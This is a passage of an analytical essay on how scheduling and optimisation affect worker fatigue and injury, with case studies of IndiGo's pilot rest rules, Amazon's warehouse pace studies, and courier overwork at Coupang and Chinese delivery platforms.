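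Scott and his co-authors suggested in MHL News that regulators consider more flexible hours rules, because small carriers lose much of their legal driving time waiting for customers to load and unload. Loosening the limit on hours would relieve the pressure to speed. Paying drivers for the time they wait would also relieve it, without changing the limit.

### IndiGo's December

IndiGo accounts for about two-thirds of India's domestic air travel, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026). In early 2024 the country's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced stricter duty limits and longer rest periods for pilots, to be phased in by November 2025. The second phase dealt mainly with night flying. Sam's *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* (2026) lists the main changes. Night duty now covered midnight to 06:00, an hour longer than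 before. Pilots could make at most two landings in that period, and in many cases could be on duty for no more than ten hours.

IndiGo's schedule collapsed a month after the second phase began. Between 3 and 5 December 2025, the airline cancelled more than 2,500 flights and delayed over 1,800 others, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. The Wire (2026) reports that a four-member DGCA committee blamed failures including "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, and weaknesses in software and management oversight. The committee also found that IndiGo's rosters left very little room to recover from disruption.

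On 3 December, IndiGo attributed the disruption to a combination of minor technology faults, the change to the winter timetable, bad weather, congestion and the new crew rules. It also told the regulator that it had misjudged how many pilots the second phase would require. These explanations are consistent with the committee's findings. Bad weather and small faults happen every winter, and a roster with a reasonable margin can absorb them. Other Indian airlines faced the same rules and cancelled far fewer flights.

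"Over-optimisation" could mean that planners gave the software too small a buffer, or that the buffer was reasonable but the company employed too few pilots to maintain it. The regulator criticised the software but took action against executives. It cautioned the chief executive, Pieter Elbers, who has since left, and ordered IndiGo to remove the senior vice president in charge of the operations control centre from operational duties.

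The DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.5 million, and required a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, to be released in stages as the airline improved its staffing and fatigue management. Most of the fine, 204 million rupees, was for 68 days of non-compliance with the new duty rules, at 3 million rupees a day.

On 5 December, with passengers still stranded, the regulator had also exempted IndiGo from parts of the night limits until 10 February 2026. The exemption covered 68 days, the same number as the daily fine. If they were the same 68 days, the hard limit had in effect become a soft one, with a penalty of 3 million rupees a day.

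The exemptions outlasted the emergency. In October 2026 the DGCA extended its temporary relaxations for a third time, to 31 March 2027. Sam explains that the relaxations allow up to three landings at night in certain time windows, on conditions that include rest twice as long as the duty. Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026) reports that the regulator says it will not ease the rules after that date. Two earlier deadlines have passed, so airlines may not believe it.

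The airlines say they can't afford the full rules yet. Their federation points to expensive fuel, closed airspace, longer routes and a weak rupee, and estimates that airlines could need about 25% more pilots under the rules. In July 2026, IndiGo's managing director, Rahul Bhatia, called for a review, arguing that the rules reduce cockpit productivity and make Indian airlines less competitive (Free Press Journal, *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules*, 2026). These costs are probably real, and they show that the limit has a high shadow price, but they aren't evidence that pilots can safely do without the rest.

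Business Today's *Inside IndiGo's FY26 hiring gap* (2026) reports that IndiGo added 18,000 flights in the year to March 2026 but only 330 pilots. Those pilots should easily cover the added flights, which average only about 49 a day. But the new rules also increase the number of pilots needed for the flights IndiGo already had. The airlines' own estimate, made while they were asking for relief, was a 25% increase. IndiGo employed roughly 5,000 pilots, so it would need about 1,250 more, and even half that number would be well above 330.

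The case for an exemption was good in the first week of December, because hundreds of thousands of people had no other way to travel. It is much weaker ten months later, when the airlines have had time to hire or to cut their timetables. In The New Indian Express' *Pilots’ body urges DGCA to strictly enforce flight duty hours* (2026), the Federation of Indian Pilots complains that temporary exemptions have turned into prolonged practice. The federation has also asked the government for a justification based on data. Its concern about incentives seems right to me, because an airline can save money by waiting for the next extension instead of immediately hiring enough pilots for the full rules.

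### When no plan fits

At IndiGo, flights were cancelled first, and crew rest requirements were relaxed afterwards. Whenever a scheduling problem is infeasible, the same choice arises between cutting work and cutting rest, and the software may make it without anyone noticing.

Suppose Olle is ill, and Karin is the only driver for the North, East and South routes, which take six, five and four hours. No plan covers all three within a ten-hour limit. Some solvers can repair an infeasible problem by finding the plan that breaks the constraints by the smallest total amount. If the routes carry 80, 60 and 50 parcels, the two main candidates are for Karin to drive all three routes and exceed the limit by five hours, or to skip East and leave 60 parcels undelivered.

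If the software measures driving time in hours, it compares 5 with 60 and sends Karin out for 15 hours. With minutes, it compares 300 with 60 and leaves the parcels at the depot. The choice between Karin's rest and the customers' parcels then depends on a unit somebody picked for convenience. To avoid this, the planner has to state in advance which constraints the software may relax and in what order.

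When a schedule reached a hard limit, SAS's optimiser could leave a flight without crew in the plan, at a high penalty, and standby staff would cover it on the day. SAS never operated a flight with fewer crew than the law required. Sometimes it paid for extra crew rather than leave a flight uncrewed in the plan. Musikka gives the example of an aircraft that reaches Helsinki late in the evening and leaves again at 06:25. The crew who bring it in can't legally fly it out, so SAS would send a second crew the day before, and about a dozen people would spend the night in a hotel for one profitable morning flight.

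Workday's *Concept* (2024), a guide to the scheduling engine in Workday's staff-management software, describes in more detail which constraints the engine relaxes first. By default, the engine treats minimum rest between shifts, maximum shift length and meal rules as fixed. If it can't find a schedule that satisfies every hard constraint, it may relax the demand for labour and the minimum weekly hours. It then leaves out the shifts it can't fill and shows the manager the gaps in cover.

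Weekly limits have less protection. Customers can choose whether maximum weekly hours and maximum working days are hard constraints or objectives. Each objective has a weight from 0 to 100, and the engine ignores any objective weighted zero. Workday's built-in weightings rank maximum weekly hours above covering demand, but managers can change the balance with sliders, and the software carries their settings forward to the next week.

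Suppose a customer sets a maximum shift of 12 hours and a minimum rest of 11 hours, and gives both weekly limits a weight of zero. The engine assigns at most one shift a day, so a person could work seven 12-hour shifts in a week, or 84 hours, without breaking any fixed rule. Each day's rest would meet the minimum, but the sleep loss would add up over the week, as it did for the volunteers on short nights in Van Dongen's experiment.

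A manager might not notice from Workday's score for a finished schedule that someone has exceeded the weekly maximum, because the score covers consistency, cover, labour cost and some of the workers' preferences, but not that limit. When a customer has asked for consistent schedules, the engine uses an earlier week as a model. If a manager made a one-off exception to the maximum shift length or a meal rule in that week, the engine may repeat the breach in the new schedule.

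When a schedule can't meet demand within drivers' limits, I think most businesses should leave some demand unmet. Customers complain about a missing route, and the manager can see the gap and act on it, but a driver's lack of sleep often goes unnoticed, even by the driver. Frequent gaps also show that the firm has too few people for the work it has promised. If the software fills them by extending shifts without flagging it, the firm gets the deliveries but never learns that it is short of drivers.

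The choice is harder in a hospital, where both an empty shift and an exhausted nurse can hurt patients. Even there, the software shouldn't decide by comparing weights. A manager can approve a longer shift for a named person, up to an outer limit that nobody can override, and the planner can enter the missed rest as a hard constraint on the following days. The DGCA's requirement of rest twice as long as the duty works similarly, because the pilot makes the extra landing at night but the airline has to provide the longer rest afterwards.

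## Work pace and injury at Amazon's warehouses

A limit on working hours doesn't limit how much work a person does in each hour. In a ten-hour shift at one of Amazon's robotic warehouses, one worker may take 1,900 items off the shelves and another 3,000. Starting in 2020, several teams inside Amazon studied whether working faster injures people, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Most of what the public knows about this research comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). They wrote it for the chairman, Bernie Sanders, who had opened the investigation by accusing Amazon of "corporate greed". They interviewed 135 of the nearly 500 workers who had come forward. Amazon gave them 285 documents, but only eight were internal papers on pace and injury, and none were emails. The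 report is therefore good evidence of what Amazon's researchers wrote, but much weaker evidence of why managers accepted or rejected their work.

### How Amazon sets the pace

Pickers in these warehouses stand at a workstation while robots bring them tall shelving units. The picker finds the right item and puts it in a bin. The robots and discipline both help set the pace. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon ranks pickers and packers by how many items they handle and automatically sends written warnings to the slowest 5%. In October 2020, workers got a warning only if they were also below half the expected pace, but it is unclear whether that condition still applies.

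Amazon replied in December 2024 that its expectations are reasonable because they reflect what staff at each site achieve in a given week. This reasoning uses current performance as a proxy for what the body can stand. The proxy is poor because strain builds up before it hurts, so a pace that nearly everyone manages in March may be injuring some of them by autumn. Ranking workers by speed has a further weakness, because there is always a slowest 5%, however fast everyone works.

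A Florida worker told the committee that Amazon still expected workers to pack 300 items an hour in hot weather. Amazon says that nearly all its North American fulfilment-centre staff work in climate-controlled buildings and anyone can take a break to cool down.

### Project Soteria

In the first months of the pandemic, injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why. The team analysed more than four million records covering about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including staffing, customer demand, the weight people lifted, disciplinary warnings and earlier injuries.

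The Senate HELP Committee reports that injuries correlated most strongly with demand at the site, items handled per hour and total weight lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. Amazon had paused those warnings in March 2020, and the team concluded that the pause had helped reduce injuries. The team also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off lowered the chance of a reported injury by 15%.

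These findings are suggestive, but Amazon had changed several things at once. In March 2020 it also stopped monitoring pace and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, while the pandemic altered who came to work and what customers ordered. Time off could lower the number of reported injuries, because a picker with a sore shoulder who can safely stay at home may recover before it becomes an injury, or may already be injured and never report it.

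The team recommended continuing the pause in warnings and testing more generous time off. Senior managers rejected both and asked for "more granular recommendations" that would not reduce productivity or delay deliveries. In August 2020 the team suggested sending warnings to the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon used the 3% threshold when it resumed warnings that October, but later went back to 5%. Its use of the 3% threshold seems to conflict with its statement that it "never used" Soteria, although it may have chosen 3% for other reasons.

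### The fastest pace at the same injury level

After the rejection, the team worked on a different problem. It had set out to reduce injuries, but the August 2020 report looked for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while "keeping injury likelihood below certain threshold levels". In the notation of an optimisation problem, this is:

maximise pace, subject to injury likelihood ≤ threshold

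For pickers in robotic warehouses, the team calculated that the pace could rise from 282 items an hour to 341 (21%) without increasing injuries. According to the Senate HELP Committee, this would have required seven other changes. These included raising staffing by 26% to its full level, increasing unpaid time off by more than 600%, and issuing far more warnings, which the same report had linked to a higher risk of injury.

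That last condition is a reason to distrust the calculation. As with rosters, searching a model for the best settings tends to pick settings where the model is wrong. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted the plan. It also couldn't tell whether 282 and 341 were speeds people worked at or speeds Amazon expected of them, so the documents don't show that this calculation made anyone work faster.

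A hard constraint may do little to protect people if it is set at the existing injury rate. Amazon's US warehouses recorded 6.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2020. At a site with 1,400 full-time workers, a threshold at that rate would allow 92 injuries a year. A plan with 92 injuries and 341 picks an hour would then beat a plan with 46 injuries and 340 picks, because the objective doesn't include any benefit from preventing injuries below the threshold. A threshold at the 2019 rate of 9.0 would allow 126 injuries at the same site. Both thresholds come from the company's records, not from any study of how much load a worker's back can safely take.

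The constraint also permits a faster pace when safety improves. More staff and more time off would presumably have reduced injuries among pickers who stayed at 282 items an hour, but in Soteria's calculation those benefits offset the harm from working faster, so pickers would have faced the same risk as before.

The calculation has some merit, however. The threshold applied to each worker's daily risk, and people who pick 21% faster need 17% fewer shifts to handle the same number of orders. Total injuries would therefore fall by 17% if orders stayed the same. Amazon also could not have used a threshold of zero, because no plan for running a warehouse would have met it. But the team could have lowered the threshold every year, or added a penalty for each injury so that preventing one still improved the score.

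### A limit of 1,940 picks

Around 2021, another team, Project Elderwand, estimated that a person could do between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift before the cumulative load on the lower back exceeded a recommended level. The team proposed the upper figure as a limit. Since a shift includes an hour of breaks, that is about 216 picks per hour worked.

Pickers averaged 2,398 items a shift, or about 266 an hour, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000 a shift. Soteria's figure of 341 an hour would have meant about 3,070 a shift. Four pickers told the Senate HELP Committee that Amazon expected them to pick at least 350 an hour.

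How much the limit would have helped is uncertain. Elderwand estimated that it would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (mostly strains and sprains) by 19.1%. The average number of picks would have fallen by the same percentage, so the estimate seems to assume that risk is proportional to picks. But Elderwand also found that each additional 100 items in a shift raised the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. If these are relative increases, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only 3% to 4%.

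To enforce the limit, the team proposed adapting software that already showed many workers a 30-second prompt each hour to stretch or breathe deeply. The new version would track each picker's pace and, if it was too fast for the limit, stop assigning work and prompt the picker to take a break. At the average pace, a picker reaches 1,940 items after about seven and a quarter hours of work, so the software would have had to add more than 100 minutes of breaks to the shift, compared with about five minutes from the existing prompts. To ship the same number of orders, Amazon would have needed 24% more pickers.

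Amazon first ran a small trial at a warehouse in Arizona. The internal proposal said that the trial would be too small to measure any effect on injuries and that its success would depend on how much it disrupted operations. Amazon's lawyers write, in a letter reproduced in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, that the software sampled people's work in a way that could not keep them under the limit, and that Amazon therefore tried other measures instead of a larger trial.

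In its public reply, Amazon says the pilot examined whether forced breaks slowed the pace and affected the rate of strain injuries, and that it "showed that the intervention was ineffective". By the lawyers' account, only the software was ineffective. If the software failed to hold workers to 1,940 picks, the pilot couldn't show whether that limit would protect their backs. The committee points out that Amazon could also have tried a lower expected pace or slower robots.

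A count of picks also leaves out posture. Amazon says its software now directs people to pick and stow products between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. If so, the safe number of picks may have risen a little since Elderwand calculated it.

Between April and June 2021, Amazon tested another way of reducing repetition at a warehouse in Washington state. Pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on a different job had 50% fewer strain injuries. Their pace dropped at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end it was higher than at the start. The 50% figure is very uncertain because one warehouse may have had few injuries in three months. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some job rotation, but the committee could not establish whether this came from the pilot.

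### Why faster workers have fewer injuries

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed slowing the robots so that a new shelving unit would arrive 10 to 15 seconds later. Amazon's head of workplace safety had already asked Core AI, a group of economists, engineers and scientists, to review the project. Core AI reanalysed Soteria's data from May 2020 to March 2022, and in its best estimate found no statistically significant relationship between pace and injury. In the raw data, faster workers had fewer injuries. People who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. Core AI advised against the trial of slower robots, and Amazon dropped it.

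Amazon's lawyers argue in the letter in Appendix C that Soteria went wrong by comparing warehouses instead of individuals. Such a comparison can indeed mislead. Suppose that pace has no effect, but eight in 100 new workers are injured each year and only four in 100 experienced ones. A fast warehouse where 80% of the staff are new will have 7.2 injuries per 100 workers, while a slow one where 20% are new will have 4.8. Anyone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the faster pace raised injuries by half.

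This objection doesn't apply to Soteria's finding about warnings, which concerned the risk to individual workers. Core AI evaluated only the proposal to slow the robots. But warnings could predict injuries without causing them. A picker whose back is starting to hurt may slow down, get a warning for it, and report the injury a week later.

Data on individuals can hide a harmful effect of pace just as easily. Suppose that picking faster raises everyone's risk of injury by a quarter, but that robust workers mostly work fast, while those who are new or have an old injury mostly work slowly.

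| | Slow workers | Fast workers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust workers | 200 | 800 |
| Injuries per 100 robust workers | 4 | 5 |
| Vulnerable workers | 800 | 200 |
| Injuries per 100 vulnerable workers | 10 | 12.5 |
| Injuries per 100 workers overall | 8.8 | 6.5 |

The fast workers have fewer injuries overall, even though each would be safer working slowly. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Amazon's lawyers cite it against Soteria, but it could equally have produced Core AI's result.

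The size of the difference that Core AI found suggests that something like this was going on. A person who picks 250 items an hour, with about half the injury rate of someone who picks 100, has only about a fifth as many injuries per item. Speed itself can hardly be that protective. Core AI's own explanation was that slow workers tend to have less skill and more "frailty", its term for a person's intrinsic likelihood of injury.

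If such differences between people are large enough to halve the injury rate, they can easily hide a moderate effect of pace. Going from 100 items an hour to 250 adds 1,350 items to a shift, which by Elderwand's estimate would raise the risk of injury by 10% to 13%. Core AI could therefore be right about which workers get injured while Elderwand is right about what happens when a given worker speeds up.

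Core AI acknowledged that it could compare people's pace and injuries only on the same day, so someone who slowed down because of pain and then reported it would count as a slow worker with an injury. It also could not follow individuals over time. A Pennsylvania worker told the Senate HELP Committee that he used to do 212 picks an hour but could do only 55 after injuring his shoulder. Soteria had found that people with a previous injury were more likely to have another, so workers like him would make a slow pace appear to increase the risk of injury.

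Core AI also didn't know how fast Amazon expected each person to work. It acknowledged that a high target might make people rush and get injured more often. A skilled picker may be comfortable at 250 items an hour, while a beginner may struggle at 150. Injuries could come from the gap between the target and what people can comfortably do, which can't be measured from their actual pace.

The committee objects that Core AI blamed workers for their own injuries. This is unfair as a criticism of the statistics, because a good analysis has to allow for differences in how much strain people can take. It is a better criticism of how Amazon used the result, because if a normal pace injures the more vulnerable workers, slowing it might still protect them.

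A third internal study, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic warehouses, but a weak correlation or none at several other types of site. An Amazon witness criticised the study for not accounting for workers' tenure. The correlation may be stronger at robotic warehouses because repetition matters most where robots bring the work to people, or because those warehouses differ in some other way.

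### The Washington case

Washington state's Department of Labor and Industries cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022, over warehouses in DuPont, Sumner and Kent. The Strategic Organizing Center, a labour group that campaigns on Amazon's injury rates, collected press reports on the Kent inspection in *Amazon on Trial*. According to these reports, a doctor and an occupational health expert spent three days using video and electronic monitors to measure how more than 50 employees stooped, lifted, reached and twisted in 12 tasks. They found hazards in almost every task. About 40% of the employees they surveyed had felt pain in the previous seven days, and two-thirds of those had taken medication for it.

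Amazon appealed to the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals. Hearings began in July 2023 and included six weeks of testimony, some of it from one of the economists behind the Core AI report. In July 2024 Judge Stephen Pfeifer ruled for Amazon. According to Insurance Journal (2024), Amazon said the judge had found too little evidence for the state's claim that the pace of work was hazardous.

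Washington Retail's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), a trade association's summary, adds that Pfeifer considered Amazon's safety programmes robust and the state's evidence unpersuasive. He saw no substantial link between high injury rates and particular jobs. Amazon's lawyers say he and the board both accepted the economist's criticisms of Soteria.

The board upheld the decision in October 2024. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reported that the department planned to appeal to the superior court, which could reconsider the case on the same record. No ruling from that court seems to have been published by early December 2026.

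This ruling deserves considerable weight because the judge heard experts from both sides under cross-examination, while the Senate staff relied on a few documents and on workers who had volunteered their stories. But the state had the burden of proof, so its failure to show that the pace was hazardous doesn't establish that the pace was safe. Records in which slow workers have more injuries would make the state's case hard to prove even if the pace was harmful.

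### Injury rates since 2019

Amazon's simplest argument is that its deliveries have become faster while its injury rate has fallen. From 2019 to 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 28%. The rate of injuries that cause someone to miss at least a day of work fell by 75%. These improvements are substantial, but they are weak evidence about picking speed, because Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and not to "pushing people harder".

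The table gives the Senate HELP Committee's figures for recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, next to the official average for warehouses with at least 1,000 workers.

| Year | Amazon's warehouses | Large US warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Amazon measures its progress from 2019, an unusually bad year when its injury rate was 24% higher than in 2017. From 2017 to 2023, the rate fell by only about 10%.

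The two sides also disagree about which warehouses to compare Amazon's with. Amazon uses large ones because its own have about 1,400 workers on average. The committee replies that only 40% of Amazon's warehouses have 1,000 workers or more, and that Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so its own workers make up most of the comparison group. The average injury rate for US warehouses of all sizes was 4.8 in 2023. Neither comparison isolates the effect of pace, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in equipment, goods and how long workers stay.

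The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025) put the 2024 injury rate at Amazon's warehouses 66% above the rate at other companies' warehouses. The rate across all of Amazon's US facilities was 6.0, compared with a target of 3.3 for 2025.

Amazon has since reported that recordable injuries at its US warehouses fell by a further 16% in 2025, for a total fall of 39% since 2019. Applied to the committee's figure of 9.0, that total fall implies a rate of about 5.5. Injuries that caused people to miss work did not fall in 2025. Injuries also fell across American business for the third year running, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025*, so part of Amazon's improvement reflects a wider decline. Full-year figures for 2026 are not available yet.

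The Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* found that injuries rose by as much as 59% during Amazon's busiest periods of 2023, such as Prime Day and Cyber Monday. But Amazon also has more new staff and longer shifts at those times, so the increase can't be attributed to the pace of work alone.

The other comparison is between warehouses with and without robots. International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study that found 77% more non-severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses, but fewer severe ones. This is consistent with robots taking over some dangerous jobs and giving people more repetitive ones, but it could also partly reflect differences in how sites record minor injuries.

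New York State has opened an investigation into an Amazon warehouse after union members complained about injuries there, according to the Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

### Separating pace from the people who keep it

Amazon could learn more about pace and injury from records it probably already has. Analysts could follow each picker for months and compare that person's fast weeks with their slow ones, so that differences between robust and vulnerable workers would not distort the results. Pain may slow people down before their injury is recorded, so the analysts could relate each injury to the person's pace a month or more earlier. They would also need to include people who had left, since those hurt most by the pace may be among them.

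The automatic warnings allow another test, known as a regression discontinuity design. Pickers just inside the slowest 5% are almost identical to those just outside it, but only the first group gets warnings. If warnings cause injuries, the injury rate should jump at the cut-off, whereas it should change smoothly if slow workers are simply more vulnerable. The analysis would have to account for any other condition for a warning, such as the half-pace rule of 2020.

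A randomised trial would be better still. Amazon could have tested the proposal to slow the robots this way, by adding the 10 to 15 seconds at workstations chosen at random. Pickers would not have selected their own pace, so any lasting difference in injuries between the two groups would have come from the delay.

Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a given reduction at the usual level of statistical significance, with half the pickers in each group, the number of injuries it must record is roughly:

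31.4 / (ln(1 − reduction))²

Detecting a 19% reduction, Elderwand's larger estimate, would require data on about 700 injuries. If 3.5 in 100 pickers have a recordable strain injury each year, that means following about 22,000 pickers for a year. Detecting a 4% reduction would require about 19,000 injuries and some 550,000 pickers. Amazon could detect the larger effect but probably not the smaller one, because pickers are only some of its more than 800,000 front-line workers in the US.

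Asking people about pain would be much quicker, because pain is far more common than recordable injury. If 40% of pickers had felt pain in the past week, as in the Kent survey, a study would need about 1,250 pickers to detect a 19% reduction and about 29,000 to detect a 4% reduction. The answers would be less reliable, since pickers would know whether their robots had slowed down and might want them to stay slow. Amazon could partly correct for this by also measuring strength and movement before and after.

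## Delivery deadlines and overwork among couriers

Amazon schedules its pickers' shifts, so its software at least has a record of their hours. A company that pays couriers by the parcel can leave hours out of its software. It sets the number of parcels and the deadline, and the couriers work for as long as the deliveries take.

Suppose that Olle leaves the delivery firm and comes back as a self-employed courier, who has to deliver 250 parcels by 07:00 for €1.20 each. His working time is:

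hours = parcels × minutes per parcel / 60

On a good night each parcel takes Olle 2.4 minutes, including the driving, and he works for ten hours. In snow each takes three minutes, so the same number of parcels takes him 12 and a half hours. When the firm paid him €20 an hour, the extra time would have cost it €50. Now it pays him €300 on either night, so an optimiser that minimises the firm's costs has no reason to give him fewer parcels in bad weather. If the firm also gives his area to someone else when he is late too often, Olle's safest option is to start earlier.

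### Coupang's night drivers

Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, promises to deliver many orders by 07:00 the next morning. Its delivery arm assigns each zone to a subcontracted outlet, which signs contracts with individual drivers. About 70% of the drivers are not regular employees (Hong, 2026, *S. Korea*, Newstapa). Under Coupang's "cleansing" system, the company could take back a zone if drivers missed their targets. Drivers regarded this as a form of dismissal (Seo, 2023, *Coupang and employees clash over spate of worker deaths*).

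The Taekbae Union, which represents delivery drivers, counted 13 deaths among Coupang's delivery workers in the four years to October 2023. The count alone can't establish overwork, because some people in any large workforce die of heart disease. The latest to die was a 60-year-old surnamed Park, who collapsed at about 04:40 during a shift from 20:00 to 07:00. The union blamed a year of night deliveries. Coupang cited initial autopsy results showing that Park's heart weighed 800 grams, compared with a normal 300, and accused the union of spreading false information. Both explanations could be partly right, since hard work is more dangerous for someone with a diseased heart.

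In November 2025 a 33-year-old driver surnamed Oh died on Jeju when his truck hit a utility pole at about 02:00. His union analysed data from Coupang's driver app for the week of 27 October to 2 November. The Asia Business Daily's *Delivery Worker in His 30s Who Died* reports that Oh typically worked from 19:00 to 06:30 and averaged 69 hours a week, or six such shifts. He handled up to 354 deliveries a day, according to The Korea Times' *Workplace deaths becoming persistent issue at Coupang* (2025). That is one every two minutes over a shift of the usual length, including the driving and a return to the depot for a second load.

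The Korea Times also wrote that Oh had worked 83.4 hours without a day off. That figure includes a 30% addition for night hours, which Korea uses when it decides whether work caused an illness. Eight hours of each shift fell between 22:00 and 06:00, so the calculation is:

69 + 6 × 8 × 0.3 = 83.4 hours

The same method helps compare Oh with other workers whose hours are in dispute. Under Korea's compensation standards, a weighted average above 60 hours a week over 12 weeks counts as strong evidence that work contributed to a heart attack or stroke.

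| Worker | Weekly hours by the clock | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|
| Oh, union's count | 69 | 83.4 |
| Park, union's count | 55 | 67 |
| Park, Coupang's count | 52 | 63 |
| Warehouse worker in Gwangju, Coupang's count | 41 | 50 |

The union calculated 71.5 hours for Park by adding 30% to every hour, including those outside the night period. If Park kept to that shift pattern for 12 weeks, even Coupang's figure of 52 hours puts him above the standard, so the difference between 52 and 55 hours matters less than it seems.

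The worker in the last row collapsed and died on a night shift later in November 2025. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025) reported that Coupang said he averaged 41 hours and asked people not to speculate about the cause. His hours alone would not be strong evidence of overwork.

Fatigue plausibly contributed to Oh's crash, but the evidence is incomplete, and grief and the dark road could also have played a part. The week the union analysed ended eight days before he died, and his father died in between. On 7 November, while Oh was in mourning, an employee of the outlet texted to ask whether he would be back the next day. He asked for one more day, returned on the 9th, and crashed early on the 10th.

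Some outlets' drivers seem to have had even less rest. Hong examined the work log of a driver named Jae-seok from December 2024 to April 2026 and found that he had worked more than six days in a row at least 20 times, and once worked 30 nights in a row. On some of the days marked "OFF", he made no deliveries but still managed other drivers until the end of the night shift. Coupang had announced a scheme to give night drivers a five-day week every other week, but it was only a recommendation, and outlets ignored it when they were busy.

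Jae-seok had also discovered that he worked for a second-tier subcontractor, so two companies took a share of his delivery fees. Coupang told Newstapa that it had always prohibited outlets from passing work on without its consent. It didn't answer Newstapa's other questions, including whether it had ever punished anyone for doing so.

### What officials found, and the role of software

The authorities have accepted at least two deaths at Coupang as work-related. Jang Deok-joon, a 27-year-old warehouse worker, died of a heart attack after a night shift in October 2020. Jeong Seul-gi, a night delivery driver, died in 2024. These decisions entitle the families to compensation, but they don't establish who set the workloads or how.

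In October 2026 the labour ministry announced the results of inspections at 105 Coupang warehouses and delivery depots. Jung (2026), in *Coupang, affiliates found to have committed 205 workplace safety violations*, reports that the violations included missing health examinations for night workers and two suspected cases of concealed accidents. The ministry had recommended changes in 2024. Coupang's companies had automated some sorting but had not carried out other measures. Officials said they would again press for lighter workloads and shorter hours.

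Investigators also found that after Jang's death, Coupang's then chief executive had told staff to "make sure there is no record that he worked hard". Staff went through surveillance footage to log the minutes Jang had spent drinking water, using the toilet and waiting. The ministry recommended against prosecution because the legal deadline had passed. It also doubted that it could prove criminal concealment, since the authorities had received a report of the death and investigators had not confirmed any interference with the approval of compensation. According to The Korea Times' *Bereaved family members denounce labor inspection results on Coupang* (2026), bereaved families accused the ministry of giving Coupang a "free pass" and asked the state auditor to examine its conduct.

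The ministry's reported findings do not mention dispatch software. Coupang's app recorded when Oh worked, but people made most of the known decisions. Coupang's managers promised delivery by 07:00 and adopted the rule on taking back zones. Outlets called drivers in on their days off, and an outlet's employee texted Oh. A company could create the same pressure without software. Software may also have decided how many parcels each zone received, but there is no public evidence that software caused any of these deaths.

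### When past deliveries set the next deadline

Software has a clearer role where a platform estimates each delivery time from earlier deliveries, because the deadline can then shrink without anyone choosing to shorten it. Suppose that riders have 40 minutes for an order and finish 5% early. If the platform resets the allowance to the average time they took, then:

next allowance = 0.95 × current allowance

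allowance after n rounds = 40 × 0.95ⁿ minutes

A more cautious platform might move the allowance only halfway towards the new average. This slows the decline but does not stop it.

| Rounds | Full adjustment | Half adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 min | 40 min |
| 1 | 38 min | 39 min |
| 5 | 31 min | 35 min |
| 10 | 24 min | 31 min |

Riders have a good reason to finish early even if nobody rewards them for it. If the allowance is 40 minutes and delivery times vary with a standard deviation of five minutes, a rider who averages 40 minutes will be late about half the time. To be late only once in 20 deliveries, the rider has to average about eight minutes less than the allowance. A platform that sets allowances from predicted average times will treat those eight minutes as spare, although they are the rider's margin for slow lifts and late kitchens. Once the platform has cut them from the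 allowance, the rider has to average another eight minutes less to be late as rarely as before.

The decline in the time allowed for deliveries ends when riders can't or won't go any faster. They start to arrive late, and if the platform includes late deliveries in its data, the average delivery time stops falling. The allowance therefore settles near the shortest time riders are willing to attempt. That time depends on the penalty for lateness, because a rider who may lose a day's pay will take more risks than one who loses nothing.

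A platform can prevent this by adding a margin to the average. In the first example, a 5.3% margin is enough to keep the allowance at 40 minutes, since 0.95 × 1.053 is about 1. The platform can also set a minimum based on distance, a safe speed and normal waiting times. This minimum must not depend on riders' recent speeds, or it will shrink too.

### Food delivery times in China

The best-known account of shrinking deadlines is an investigation that the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. Riders for Meituan, China's largest food-delivery platform, told the magazine that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had been 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Cutting the limit by 5% each round would bring it from 60 minutes to 38 in about nine rounds.

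The figures are consistent with the loop, but also with other explanations. Platforms were recruiting more riders and combining orders more efficiently, and managers could have decided to offer faster delivery. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the platform's data on how the allowance changed after riders finished early, on routes where nothing else had changed.

Meituan and its rival Ele.me responded within days. Meituan said it would give riders eight minutes of flexibility, and Ele.me let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. If the platform added eight minutes to a 40-minute allowance only once, the loop would remove them within four rounds. The extra time would last only if the platform added it to every new estimate.

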